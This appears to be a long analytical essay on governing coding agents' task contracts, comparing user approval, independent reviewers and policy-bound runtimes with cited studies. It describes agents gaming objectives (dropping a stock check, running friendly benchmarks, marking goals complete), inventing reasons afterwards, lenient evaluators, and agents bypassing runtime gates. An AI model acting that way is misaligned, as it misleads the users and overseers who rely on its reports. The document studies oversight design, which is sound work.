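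Each request also needs a time limit. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, usually blocking the operation. For an amendment, the safe default is to keep the old contract in force, because otherwise an agent could change its objective by asking when nobody is available to answer. While it waits, the agent can do work that is useful under either version, such as speeding up a database query.

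Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, in which the subordinate goes ahead and the superior can reverse the decision later. She will do so only when leaving it in place would harm her more than reversing it. This suits changes that are easy to undo. Shavit and colleagues likewise say that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval first. Under this arrangement, an agent could start running a second benchmark alongside the old one, but it should not remove the stock check from a live shop.

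OpenAI's suggested starter prompt for Codex Goals tells the agent to continue "without stopping until" it reaches a verifiable end state, with no step for the user to accept the result. If the user is to decide when a goal is met, the software needs another status, such as "submitted". The agent would submit its work with the evidence, and the user would either accept it or send it back, naming the term it fails to meet. If the user sends it back because they now want a new target of 100 ms, the software should record an amendment to the contract, since the agent met the old target.

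Acceptance also means more if the user has seen the work in progress. Shavit and colleagues suggest making agents stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. They also suggest keeping a ledger of the agent's actions, which lets the user follow the work without slowing it much.

### What the user needs to see at 135 ms

Each of the agent's three possible requests calls for different information.

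Before deciding on the 140 ms target, the user most needs to know that approval would complete the task immediately. The user should also see what the agent has tried, what a few more hours would cost, and any measurement behind the claim that 120 ms is out of reach. Only the user can say why the target was 120 ms. A result of 135 ms may be acceptable if 120 was just a round number, but not if the shop has promised 120 ms to a partner. The user can also refuse the change, close the task as out of budget and still use the faster code, so the record stays accurate and the shop loses nothing.

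For the stock test, "remove one slow test" is an accurate but incomplete description of the request. The description should also include the removal of the stock check itself and the number of purchases that check stopped last month. With those facts, a shop owner can weigh refunds and angry customers against 20 milliseconds, probably better than a programmer who knows the code but not the business.

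Before deciding whether to approve the new benchmark, the user should see the current code's results on both benchmarks and how closely each matches the shop's recent traffic. If the unchanged code already scores 118 ms on the new one, approving it would again finish the job at once. The user may also know things that past traffic cannot show, for example that a sale next month will bring much larger baskets.

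Showing the user related requests together also helps. Suppose the agent says that the payment provider alone takes 125 ms, and also that dropping the stock check would bring the total down to 115 ms. If every purchase on the benchmark waits for the provider, the two claims cannot both be true. A user who saw the requests hours apart could easily miss the contradiction.

### A user who cannot judge the work

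Many people use coding agents because they can't program. If the shop owner doesn't understand the agent's explanation, E is close to zero in Aghion and Tirole's model, and the right to decide seems to be worth nothing.

An uninformed user can still demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. In a variant of their model where one project would harm the superior, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her hard information that rules that project out. A shop owner can likewise refuse to consider 140 ms until someone has timed the payment provider separately. Vaguer claims, such as that further gains aren't worth the complexity, remain soft however often the owner asks. Shavit and colleagues also warn that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards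 is likely to make up its reasons.

The stronger reply is that the user can appoint someone else. Fama and Jensen observe that most shareholders in large corporations are not qualified to take part in decisions, so they delegate ratification and monitoring. The key requirement is that the people who manage a decision don't also have exclusive control over it. Similarly, a shop owner could hire a programmer to examine requests and finished work, while keeping the right to replace them.

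This reply weakens the case for the user a good deal, because the programmer now has most of the real authority. It weakens the case less for changing the objective than for declaring it met. The owner can decide whether to tolerate overselling once somebody has explained the consequences, because that is a business question. Whether the code meets all the terms of the contract is a technical question, and an unqualified owner's signature adds little evidence that it does. The signature may still matter for other reasons, including how the law treats an owner who approves an agent's work after the fact.

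### Users who disagree

The argument so far has assumed a single user with a settled view, but a shop may have several managers with a legitimate say. Suppose three of them are choosing between accepting 140 ms, dropping the stock test, and paying the agent to keep working under the old contract. They rank the options like this:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
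| Sales | Drop the test | Keep working | Accept 140 ms |
| Finance | Accept 140 ms | Drop the test | Keep working |
| Operations | Keep working | Accept 140 ms | Drop the test |

Two of the three prefer dropping the test to more work, two prefer more work to accepting 140 ms, and two prefer accepting 140 ms to dropping the test. These majorities form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, so the result depends on the order of the votes. An agent that first asked them to choose between dropping the test and more work, then put the winner against 140 ms, would get its 140 ms target.

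A better voting rule would not entirely remove the difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that people's judgments of their own welfare don't by themselves add up to a coherent measure of what is best for the group. The group also has to decide which values to pursue, and its decision will go against some members.

The best reply is to settle who decides before the work starts. Fama and Jensen note that even large law and accounting partnerships, whose partners are all experts, delegate some decisions because involving everyone would cost too much. The task contract could name an owner for each term, with sales responsible for the latency target, operations for the stock check and finance for the budget. The agent would need approval from the owner of every term a change affects, so sales could not drop the stock check without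 operations' approval.

The default also matters when managers disagree. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. If an agent's amendment takes effect unless all the managers object, the agent gets its way whenever they disagree. Requiring approval from all the relevant owners instead keeps the old contract in force until they agree to change it.

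Naming owners makes the user's authority workable, but it weakens the claim that users have this authority because they bear the result. The shop's rules would give operations control of the stock check, while the customers who pay for missing goods would have no say. If the managers cannot agree on who owns a term, the agent has no one whose approval it can rely on and should report the task as blocked.

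## The case for an independent reviewer

Many users lack the skill to judge whether finished code meets its contract, and others lack the time to check it properly. The agent that wrote the code knows it, but has more reason than anyone to accept its own work. The argument for an independent reviewer is that someone competent who had no part in the work should certify it.

Human contractors have a reason to approve their own work, since acceptance brings payment and ends the job. An AI agent's training may have rewarded passing results, and six hours into a task its context is full of its own arguments for the choices it made. Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent critical of its own output. But in early runs, the separate evaluator still identified real faults, reasoned that they weren't serious, and approved the work. The developer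 had to read the evaluator's logs and correct its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

Companies have long separated doing work from checking it. The employee who pays suppliers usually doesn't also reconcile the bank statement, because one person doing both could hide a false payment. Directors prepare a company's annual accounts, and an outside firm audits them against accounting standards that neither wrote. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, argues that auditing and peer review are valuable because they keep the checker's judgment free of the biases that shaped the work. Products for checking agents' work vary widely in how far they keep the checker free of those biases.

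### How Claude Code judges a goal

Claude Code has a command, /goal, that gives the power to close a task to a second model. It works as follows:

1. The user types the command and a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters. The agent starts work at once, with the condition as its instruction.
2. Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. If the agent still has work running in the background, the software postpones this check.
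3. The small model returns a verdict with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent receives the reason as guidance. "Met" ends the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" ends the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator can't reword the condition. Only one goal can be active in a session, and the user sets it, replaces it by setting another, or clears it. The user therefore changes the objective and the evaluator, a second model, declares it met, whereas in Codex Goals the working agent can mark its own goal complete.

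The evaluator reads only the conversation and can't run programs or open files, so it judges what the agent has shown. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, with a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints that must hold along the way. For the checkout, the condition might require the agent to run the benchmark and show a result below 120 ms, then run the correctness suite and show that no test file has changed.

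If the agent does all this and 118 ms appears in the conversation, the evaluator has reasonable evidence. If the agent announces success without running anything, the evaluator has good grounds to refuse. But it can't detect a change that the conversation doesn't show, such as an edit made by a script whose contents the agent never displayed. "Impossible" verdicts have the same weakness. If the agent writes that the payment provider takes 125 ms but never times it, the evaluator has no evidence beyond the agent's statement.

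The three verdicts also don't cover an exhausted budget. Anthropic suggests limiting a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read literally, that condition is met after 20 turns even if the checkout is still too slow, so the evaluator could record a run that ran out of turns as achieved. A user who adds such a clause should read the evaluator's reason before relying on the verdict.

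Claude Code also has an experimental feature that lets a second agent inspect files and use other tools, for up to 50 turns, before it decides whether the first may stop. This gives the reviewer much better evidence. But Anthropic notes that this version doesn't support the "impossible" verdict, so the reviewer can only accept the work or send the agent back. Some models cheated less on impossible programming tasks when they had an honest way to stop, and this version removes that kind of option.

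### Reviewers that inspect the work

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects the work at every stage of a long task. Its manager keeps the record of the task, chooses the next subtask and writes that subtask's acceptance criteria. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor then examines the resulting files, logs, tests or screens, using tools that are supposed to leave the work unchanged.

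The auditor can use the executor's report to find the relevant files, but must base its conclusions on what it observes itself. It classifies the subtask as complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately records any sign of tampering. The software also monitors the auditor, and if the auditor alters the work, its report can't count as proof of completion.

After each audit, the manager chooses one of four decisions:

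- EXECUTE starts another subtask.
- DONE closes the task, when the audited record satisfies the original request.
- BLOCKED means that no permitted action can advance what remains.
- ASK means that the manager needs information or authorisation from the user.

The manager has no access to the computer, so it can't open the checkout or run the benchmark. It works only from the original task, its own records and the audit reports, so an attractive result or a confident claim from the executor shouldn't sway it. But it also can't spot what the auditors missed.

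One test task required an agent to use the word processor LibreOffice to apply heading styles throughout a document. An agent working alone edited the underlying file instead and stopped once the headings looked right. It scored zero because it hadn't followed the required procedure. In the three-role system, the executor used LibreOffice, and the auditor read the underlying file to confirm that all 15 headings had the correct style. An image of the page would not have been enough to confirm this, because text can look like a heading without having a heading style.

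Ma and colleagues ran the system on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles. It passed 80.7% of the tasks, against 51.8% for the same model working alone in Claude Code. The system added the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of auditing. Auditors used between 19% and 38% of the system's tokens, depending on the benchmark, and were the main source of overhead. The whole system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the single agent on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

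Results got worse on some kinds of work, including the data-science tasks in Terminal-Bench, where successes fell from 19 of 24 trials to 16, a difference that could be chance. Careful inspection doesn't help if the auditor is checking for the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues point out that success in such tasks can depend on hidden thresholds or conventions, and that a misread contract can lead to a "confidently verified wrong answer".

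Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, requires a written standard for judging the work. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a description of the result and a rubric, a list of criteria for judging it. A grader with its own context window marks the work against each criterion. If the work falls short, the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again, up to a limit of three rounds by default and 20 at most. A run that reaches the limit without satisfying the rubric gets a different result from one that satisfies it.

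In *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the service, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The grader used the same model and tools as the writer, but started afresh each round and couldn't see the writer's reasoning. It opened every cited web page and searched for the quoted words. It rejected the first draft partly because the source for a charging company's losses was a news article, when the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The second draft cited a document on the financial regulator's website, but the grader identified it as a press release and rejected that draft too. It accepted the third draft about 13 minutes after the start.

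This was a much closer check than most users would make, but the grader still missed a faulty quotation. The rubric required each quotation to support its claim. In the accepted brief, the quotation for the company's loss is only the heading of a financial table and doesn't state the loss. The filing presumably gives the figure further down, so the brief may well be accurate, but it didn't meet the rubric as written.

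Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak power use), the grader can pass the brief for having a paragraph on the subject. The grader has to find a specific figure if the rubric requires one, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs.

### Degrees of independence

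A reviewer can be independent in one respect and not in another. Claude Code's goal evaluator is usually a different model from the working agent, but all its evidence comes from that agent. The auditors in LongHorizon-Harness collect their own evidence, but in the main experiments they ran on the same model as the executor.

The easiest way to make a reviewer more independent is to give it a fresh context. It doesn't see the earlier reasoning, so it can't simply continue it, though the benefit may be small. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the pieces look for the errors. Each review's score, from 0 to 100%, combined the share of planted errors it found with the share of its complaints that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, better than the 21.7% for second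 reviews in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to 28.6% to establish that a new session was better.

Using a different model as the reviewer should help if it misses different errors. In the later experiment, Song used the same material, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and compared a fresh Claude review with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, but only 35 of those appeared in both reviews. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

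Changing the model also introduced new mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms from reviewers outside the Claude family seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool didn't exist. The exact numbers are tentative because both of Song's papers are single-author preprints, and a program rather than a person matched complaints to errors.

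When deciding whether to close a task, different evidence probably matters more than a different model. Suppose the agent runs the checkout benchmark with unusually small baskets and gets 115 ms. A reviewer that reads only that result will see 115 ms, whichever company trained it, while even a copy of the working agent would get the real figure by running the approved benchmark itself. None of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of independence, so this conclusion is inferred from how the systems work.

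A company that sells both the agent and the reviewer has a commercial interest in tasks ending in success. The shop could avoid this conflict of interest by hiring an outside testing firm. But if the firm's reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, the two may still make the same mistakes. The firm also depends on the shop or the agent for access, so the shop should let it run its own tests rather than send it a report.

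A human expert doesn't share the agent's training and may question the standard itself. An engineer who has worked on online shops would probably ask why the stock test exists before accepting a test suite without it. But experts are expensive and slow, and may approve work without looking closely if they have too much to review. They are most useful where a mistake would be serious and the contract leaves a lot to judgment.

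### How much a review adds

The value of a review depends on the quality of the work that reaches it. Let p be the share of finished work that is correct before review. Let a be the share of correct work that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of incorrect work that it accepts. The share of accepted work that is correct is then:

a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of an agent's tasks are correct, and that the reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 tasks, the reviewer accepts 75.5 on average, of which 66.5 are correct and 9 are incorrect. Review raises the share of correct work from 70% to about 88%, but roughly one accepted task in eight is still a false completion.

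With these numbers, the best way to improve the reviewer is to make it reject more bad work. Accepting every correct task, with nothing else changed, would raise the share only to 89%, while accepting 10% of incorrect tasks instead of 30% would raise it to 96%. Nowicki and Bhat give similar advice, since a grader that is too strict adds a round, while one that is too lenient ends the process with a bad version. Strictness can do more harm than that, however, if the agent damages finished work while trying to satisfy a mistaken objection.

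Adding a second reviewer, and closing the task only if both accept, can make review stricter only if the two make different errors. If their errors are independent, they both accept about 63.2 of the 70 correct tasks and 2.7 of the 30 incorrect ones, so about 96% of accepted work is correct, but 6.8 correct tasks are rejected instead of 3.5. If their errors are identical, the second reviewer never changes the outcome, and the share of accepted work that is correct stays at 88%.

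Real models fall in between. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%.

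*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in another panel, where ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. It also found that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Kohli reports higher figures for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions. That comparison favours people, because any mistake shared by most of the annotators would have counted as the right answer.

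In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The chance that two reviewers both accept an incorrect task is b² + r × b × (1 − b), where b is the chance that one reviewer accepts it and r is the correlation. With b at 0.30 and r at 0.39, that chance is about 17%, compared with 9% for independent reviewers. If the same correlation holds for correct work, about 93% of accepted tasks would be correct. Judging sentences is very different from judging a checkout, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. But 96% is probably too high an estimate for two similar reviewers.

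Checking repeatedly also gives a reviewer more chances to accept unfinished work. Claude Code's evaluator returns a verdict after every turn. If it had a 30% chance of wrongly accepting an unfinished task each time, and its errors were independent, the chance of a wrong acceptance within five turns would be 83%. The real risk should be lower, because verdicts on the same growing conversation are unlikely to be independent and the agent may fix the work in the meantime. Still, an error rate that is tolerable for a single final check may be too high for a reviewer that can end the task after any turn.

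### Whether the reviewer should also amend

This argument assumes that the reviewer can't change the standard it checks the work against. If the reviewer can relax the target to 140 ms, it can pass a checkout running at 135 ms and is no longer checking the work against what the user approved. The working agent could also finish by persuading the reviewer that the target was unreasonable.

The standard itself may be wrong, because the target is unreachable or the benchmark is outdated. A reviewer who has just examined the work is well placed to notice such faults.

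But a reviewer can report a faulty standard without having the power to rewrite it. In Managed Agents, the grader returns "failed" if the description and the rubric contradict each other, and the run ends without the grader choosing between them. The manager in LongHorizon-Harness can ask the user for authorisation. The reviewer in *Argus* had no power to change the task. Any of these arrangements lets a reviewer stop wasted work without changing the contract.

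It's harder to keep a reviewer from changing the standard through interpretation, but a detailed contract limits the reviewer's discretion as well as the agent's. In the charging-station example, the task asked for the economics of a named operator, and Nowicki and Bhat's rubric defined this as a net profit or loss taken from an official filing. This refinement was written down before work began, where the user could read it. If the rubric had repeated the task's vague wording, the grader would have had to decide what counted, perhaps differently each round.

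A reviewer can more safely help set the standard before the work begins, when there is no disappointing result to excuse. In the system that built the retro game maker, Anthropic had the building agent propose what it would make at each stage and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed, before the builder wrote any code. They settled on 27 criteria for the stage that included the level editor. But the user didn't approve any of these criteria, and two models can easily agree on something the user doesn't want.

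Once work is under way, a reviewer is better at checking the reasons for an amendment than at deciding whether to make it. It can time the payment provider or compare the old benchmark with last month's traffic, but it can't tell from the code whether the shop promised a partner 120 ms. The user could decide in advance to allow a 140 ms target if the reviewer measures the provider at more than 110 ms. The reviewer would then be applying a condition the user had approved, and the shop could have someone else check the finished checkout against the new target.

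## The case for a policy-bound runtime

A policy-bound runtime is software that applies rules the user or their organisation fixed before the work began. For example, a shop may have agreed in advance to accept 140 ms when the payment provider is slow enough. Once someone has measured the provider, applying that condition takes no expertise, so ordinary software could do it.

A policy-bound runtime can avoid some weaknesses of users and reviewers. A user who has already approved thirty requests may stop reading them closely. A model acting as reviewer can find a real fault and then decide it is acceptable, as Anthropic's evaluator did in early runs. A program that compares 135 with 120 gives the same answer every time, and it can run before every action, even while the user is asleep. The agent's arguments can't change the result, because the program reads only the number.

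On this view, therefore, an agent's permissions should never change just because it explains why it needs a new objective and a reviewer agrees. They should stay the same until the change passes the runtime's rules. The agent could still mislead the runtime by supplying a false number, so the runtime needs its own source of facts.

### Rules that run at set moments

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025; later presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user before any money moves.

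A rule can run before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent tries to finish. The shop could use the last kind to control when the task can be closed. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the rule would look up the latest result on the approved benchmark and alert the user if it was not below 120 ms. The language lets a rule stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the agent's own model to re-examine its plan. Re-examination loses much of the benefit of a fixed rule, because the model again decides what to do next.

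The experiments tested rules for preventing dangerous actions, not for catching false claims of completion. An agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in some hazardous categories, such as those likely to break things, when it had no rules, and none when it had them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In tests on risky programs, the rules flagged 333 programs that a coding agent was about to run. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of these harmless and let them run. About one in six flags was therefore a false alarm that a person had to identify.

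Wang and colleagues' software took a few milliseconds to check a rule, while the coding agent ran for about 25 seconds on average, so the checks are fast enough to run at every step.

### Why a list of permitted actions is not enough

The most familiar kind of rule is a list of actions that an agent may take. Zhu and Wang use their example of a failed software deployment to show why such a list can't protect an objective. The list contains three actions:

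- select a version of the code that nobody has reviewed
- record a review of that version
- route production traffic, meaning real users, to the selected version

The only outcome the contract forbids is production traffic reaching code that still needs a review. In the safe order, the agent selects the code, records the review and then routes the traffic. In the unsafe order, it selects the code and immediately routes the traffic. Both orders use only actions on the list of permitted actions.

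When the agent asks to route traffic, a program that checks only the list and the requested action gets the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. It must either allow the unsafe order or block the safe one along with it. A better list wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in what the agent did earlier. Zhu and Wang prove this in general terms and acknowledge that access control research established the underlying point long ago.

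The program therefore has to remember what has happened. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds a general theory on this. It defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the path it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and shared records about the organisation's other agents. The output is meant as the probability that the action would break the policy. A list of permitted actions is the special case that ignores the path. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't count as a policy, because it makes a bad action less likely without preventing it.

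One of their example policies blocks a high-risk agent from acting outside the organisation unless its path already contains a human approval. A similar rule requiring a recorded review before any routing would distinguish the safe order from the unsafe one.

In this theory, a person's approval is one step on the path. The policy determines when the agent needs approval and what that approval allows it to do next. Kaptein and colleagues treat a model that judges another model's work in the same way. A rule can require the reviewer's verdict, but the verdict alone doesn't give the agent permission. The policy must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Otherwise, an auditor couldn't check a past decision by reproducing it.

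The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a system of this kind.

### Checking a new subgoal

An agent can also go wrong by changing its goal. In the deployment example, the agent does this when it replans and adopts "production responds" as its completion condition. Zhu and Wang's main proposal is to require authorisation for every change of subgoal before the agent can act on it.

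They call the approved contract the root task contract, because every subgoal branches from it. The contract records the terms of the task, such as its forbidden states and closing condition, along with an identifier, the starting state and an epoch, which identifies a fixed version of the contract. A program must be able to check all of these parts. For the checkout, the closing condition would refer to a recorded measurement on a named benchmark. The agent can describe its subgoals in prose for auditors, but the checker ignores these descriptions.

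To create, replace or delegate a subgoal, the agent submits the change together with structured evidence. The checker then applies seven tests, which amount to three requirements:

- The proposal must belong to this task and be up to date. It has to identify the current contract, the active goal above it, and the current versions of the rules and recorded facts.
- The proposal must not permit anything new. Every sequence of actions it could lead to must be one that the contract still allows, given what the agent has already done. No sequence may reach a forbidden state or break a condition that has to hold throughout, and the subgoal must stay within the resource limits of both the goal above it and the contract.
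- The proposal must not demand less. Unmet obligations carry over unless independent evidence shows that the agent has met them. Completing the subgoal and the remaining planned work must also guarantee that the goal above it succeeds.

Together, the last two requirements let a program test for refinement and let the agent change its method without asking the user. The checker evaluates a replacement subgoal from the current state of the work, so a new plan can't restore a resource the agent has used up.

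The checker returns one of four verdicts:

- *Allow* means that the proposal passes every test, and it takes effect.
- *Deny* means that the checker has found a definite violation.
- *Indeterminate* means that the checker can't settle the question, for example because a measurement is missing or the plan is too large to examine.
- *Reauthorize* means that the rules or the relevant facts have changed since the agent prepared its evidence, so the task pauses until the checker approves the plan again.

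Only *Allow* lets the agent proceed, so a missing measurement blocks it just as a violation would. A lenient reviewer might let the agent proceed without the measurement.

In the deployment example, the checker denies the new plan before the agent can route any traffic, because the plan leads to a forbidden state and because "production responds" doesn't guarantee what the original goal required. Even after an *Allow*, each action must pass a second gate, which reserves a single-use permission for that exact action.

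The contract lists the kinds of evidence that can satisfy an obligation, and the checker must be able to verify that evidence independently. The agent therefore can't ensure the safe order just by writing "reviewed" in a log.

### Closing the task and starting a new epoch

Zhu and Wang apply equally strict rules to closure. The root task can close only if all of the following are true:

- The task is running and not paused.
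- Every subgoal that the task depends on has been resolved.
- The agent's actions form a complete sequence that the contract permits.
- The agent has met every obligation.
- The closing condition holds.

If the agent cancels a subgoal that the closing condition still depends on, it has to complete replacement work. Neither an explanation from the agent nor a favourable opinion from a reviewer could close the checkout task at 135 ms.

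These rules leave out some outcomes that a long task needs. The protocol allows the root task to be active, suspended or closed, and the agent can cancel only subgoals. No operation records the whole task as impossible or out of budget. If 120 ms is unreachable, the task stays open until somebody outside the protocol intervenes. A working product would need to add these outcomes.

The user may still decide to accept 140 ms, but this creates a new root contract instead of editing the existing task. The user has to authorise the new contract, which begins a new epoch with a new execution. Any evidence the agent prepared for the old contract no longer counts, and earlier actions count only if the new contract explicitly accepts them.

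The other checks depend on this elaborate procedure for changing one number. The checker compares every proposal with the root contract, so an agent that could lower the target in an ordinary step could then get any easier subgoal approved.

Epochs also keep the history accurate. The record would show that the agent didn't reach 120 ms under the first contract and that the user then accepted 140 ms under a second. Even if the existing code satisfied the second contract immediately, a later reader wouldn't mistake that for success under the first.

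### What the proofs guarantee

The first of Zhu and Wang's two main theorems concerns safety. If their assumptions hold, the agent's actions always form a sequence that the contract permits, and no action that passes the gate produces a forbidden state. Subgoals also stay within the resource limits and can't drop an unmet obligation.

The second theorem concerns success. If the root task closes, its final state satisfies the contract's closing condition, provided that the same assumptions hold, the runtime has properly validated the lowest-level subgoals that closed, and the agent has met all the required obligations. This rules out false completion, within the limits of what the contract describes, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever finish.

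Both theorems rest on eight assumptions, which come down to these:

- Every action that the contract protects against goes through the gate, and the action that the computer performs is the one the gate approved.
- The runtime's description of the world covers what each action can do, and its description of each plan covers every way the plan could continue.
- The checker works correctly, and the system handles new facts, new goals and actions in a single consistent order.
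- The first goal matches the contract, and the task has only one user and one root contract.

Coding agents make the first assumption hard to satisfy. An agent that can run any program could write one that bypasses the gate by contacting the production server directly. Kaptein and colleagues identify this weakness in their own theory and say that organisations must restrict the agent's ability to run code or isolate the code it runs. A shop could more easily guard the one route by which new code reaches its live site than every file the agent edits on a test machine.

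The second assumption matters as much. If the description of forbidden states omits overselling, the theorem does not protect against it. The proof covers only the shop described in the contract, which may differ from the real one.

### How the system performed in tests

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same contract, starting point and tools, but one continued legitimately and the other drifted, for example by widening its scope or relying on outdated evidence. Half the pairs used task outlines from public benchmarks.

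The system completed all 48 legitimate cases and let none of the drifted ones reach a forbidden state. It denied 43 of the drifted cases and required reauthorisation in the other five. It issued 38 of those denials before the agent had taken any protected action.

The researchers also ran the cases through five simpler controls. Each of these completed all 48 legitimate cases too, so the controls differed only in how they handled drift:

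| Control | Drifted cases stopped in time (of 48) | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 |
| Each action checked against its declared purpose | 9 | 33 |
| Final state checked after the work | 4 | 33 |
| Whole planned sequence checked against the history | 37 | 0 |
| Full system | 48 | 0 |

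Checking the final state revealed all 33 forbidden outcomes, but only after they had happened. A reviewer who sees nothing until the end would also find violations too late to prevent them. Late detection may be good enough for code on a test machine, which the user can discard, but not for a change that has already reached customers.

Checking the agent's whole planned sequence of actions against its history, without the rest of the system, prevented every forbidden state but let through 11 drifted cases. Five expanded the agent's resources, five used outdated evidence, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. The test didn't give this control the information it needed to catch these violations, so the gap follows from the test's design. In these test cases, most of the benefit came from tracking the agent's past actions and checking its plan in advance. The other checks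 caught specific violations that a history of actions doesn't reveal.

The results are good evidence that the software does what the theory requires, but weak evidence about real work. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and both authors list a company, Accentrust, alongside their universities. They wrote the 96 cases themselves, and these contain only 25 distinct structures. Every case uses a finite set of actions and facts that a program can check.

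The tests also didn't use a language model to plan the work. The researchers passed 32 cases through the tool-calling code of two public benchmarks to show that the system could connect to existing agent software, but they had fixed the operations in advance. The tests therefore don't show how often a real agent would propose a bad subgoal, or whether it could supply the evidence needed for a good one.

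The checker is also limited in the size of task it can handle. It took a median of 84 millionths of a second to decide on a new subgoal, but the number of possible action sequences can grow very quickly. Two subgoals of four actions each, if they can run at the same time, allow 70 different orders. Three subgoals of eight actions each allow about 9.5 billion. The current software accepts at most 64 goals per task and 256 sequences per goal, each up to 64 actions long, and returns *Indeterminate* for anything larger. A long coding task would soon exceed these limits if every edit counted as an action, so the contract would have to focus on the few actions that matter most, such as changing a test or releasing code.

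### Who writes the rules

The main objection to a policy-bound runtime is that it enforces a contract even if the contract is unwise. Zhu and Wang accept that their system doesn't guarantee that the user chose a desirable contract and can't detect consequences that nobody described. If the checkout benchmark is outdated, the runtime will still require the agent to meet it.

Somebody also has to write the rules, and good ones are hard to write. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from descriptions of the risks and, in most tests, some examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases and prevented five of eight traffic violations in tests of self-driving cars.

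Some rules were too narrow. When the examples named particular sensitive files, the model could write a rule that protected those files but not similar ones. Other rules were too broad. Given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

A checkout contract could fail in either way. A rule that protects the test files by name might not cover the settings file that determines which tests run. A rule against changing any test would stop the agent from repairing a broken one.

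Rules that are sensible individually can also cause trouble together. Kaptein and colleagues combine the outputs of several policies, p₁, p₂ and so on, into the chance that an action breaks at least one of them:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If ten policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined figure is about 40%, which could be enough to stop the agent even though no single policy raises much concern. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. They also acknowledge that these scores aren't yet reliable probabilities. Making them reliable would take a large collection of past runs in which people had marked the real violations, and none large enough exists. Kyvvu's own software treats its scores as rough measures of severity.

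One response is to let a model draft the contract but give the draft no force until somebody approves it. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes this for OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one application act on a person's behalf in another. OAuth gives an agent access tokens, which let it use particular resources. McGuinness objects that nothing connects these tokens to the one task the user approved.

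The proposal adds a "mission", a structured record of the task that a person approves and that nobody can alter undetected. A model can draft the mission from the user's request. A trusted authority then checks the draft, narrows it where necessary and obtains approval, and only the approved version gives the agent any access. If the task requires wider access, the agent needs a new mission, much as a new root contract starts a new epoch. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, not an adopted standard.

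Approval keeps the drafting model from granting itself power, but it doesn't make the draft correct. Hingnikar and Aguiar, who work at the identity company Okta, stress in their presentation *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring a user's intent is still an unsolved problem. They quote McGuinness's own advice to rely first on containment when nobody can predict an agent's path. McGuinness would treat mission drafting "more as a governance record than as a safety guarantee".

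A runtime's authority comes from decisions that people made before the work began, when they knew least about it. Its fixed rules therefore preserve an early version of the user's judgment rather than replacing that judgment, and somebody has to revise them as the work reveals what the early version missed.

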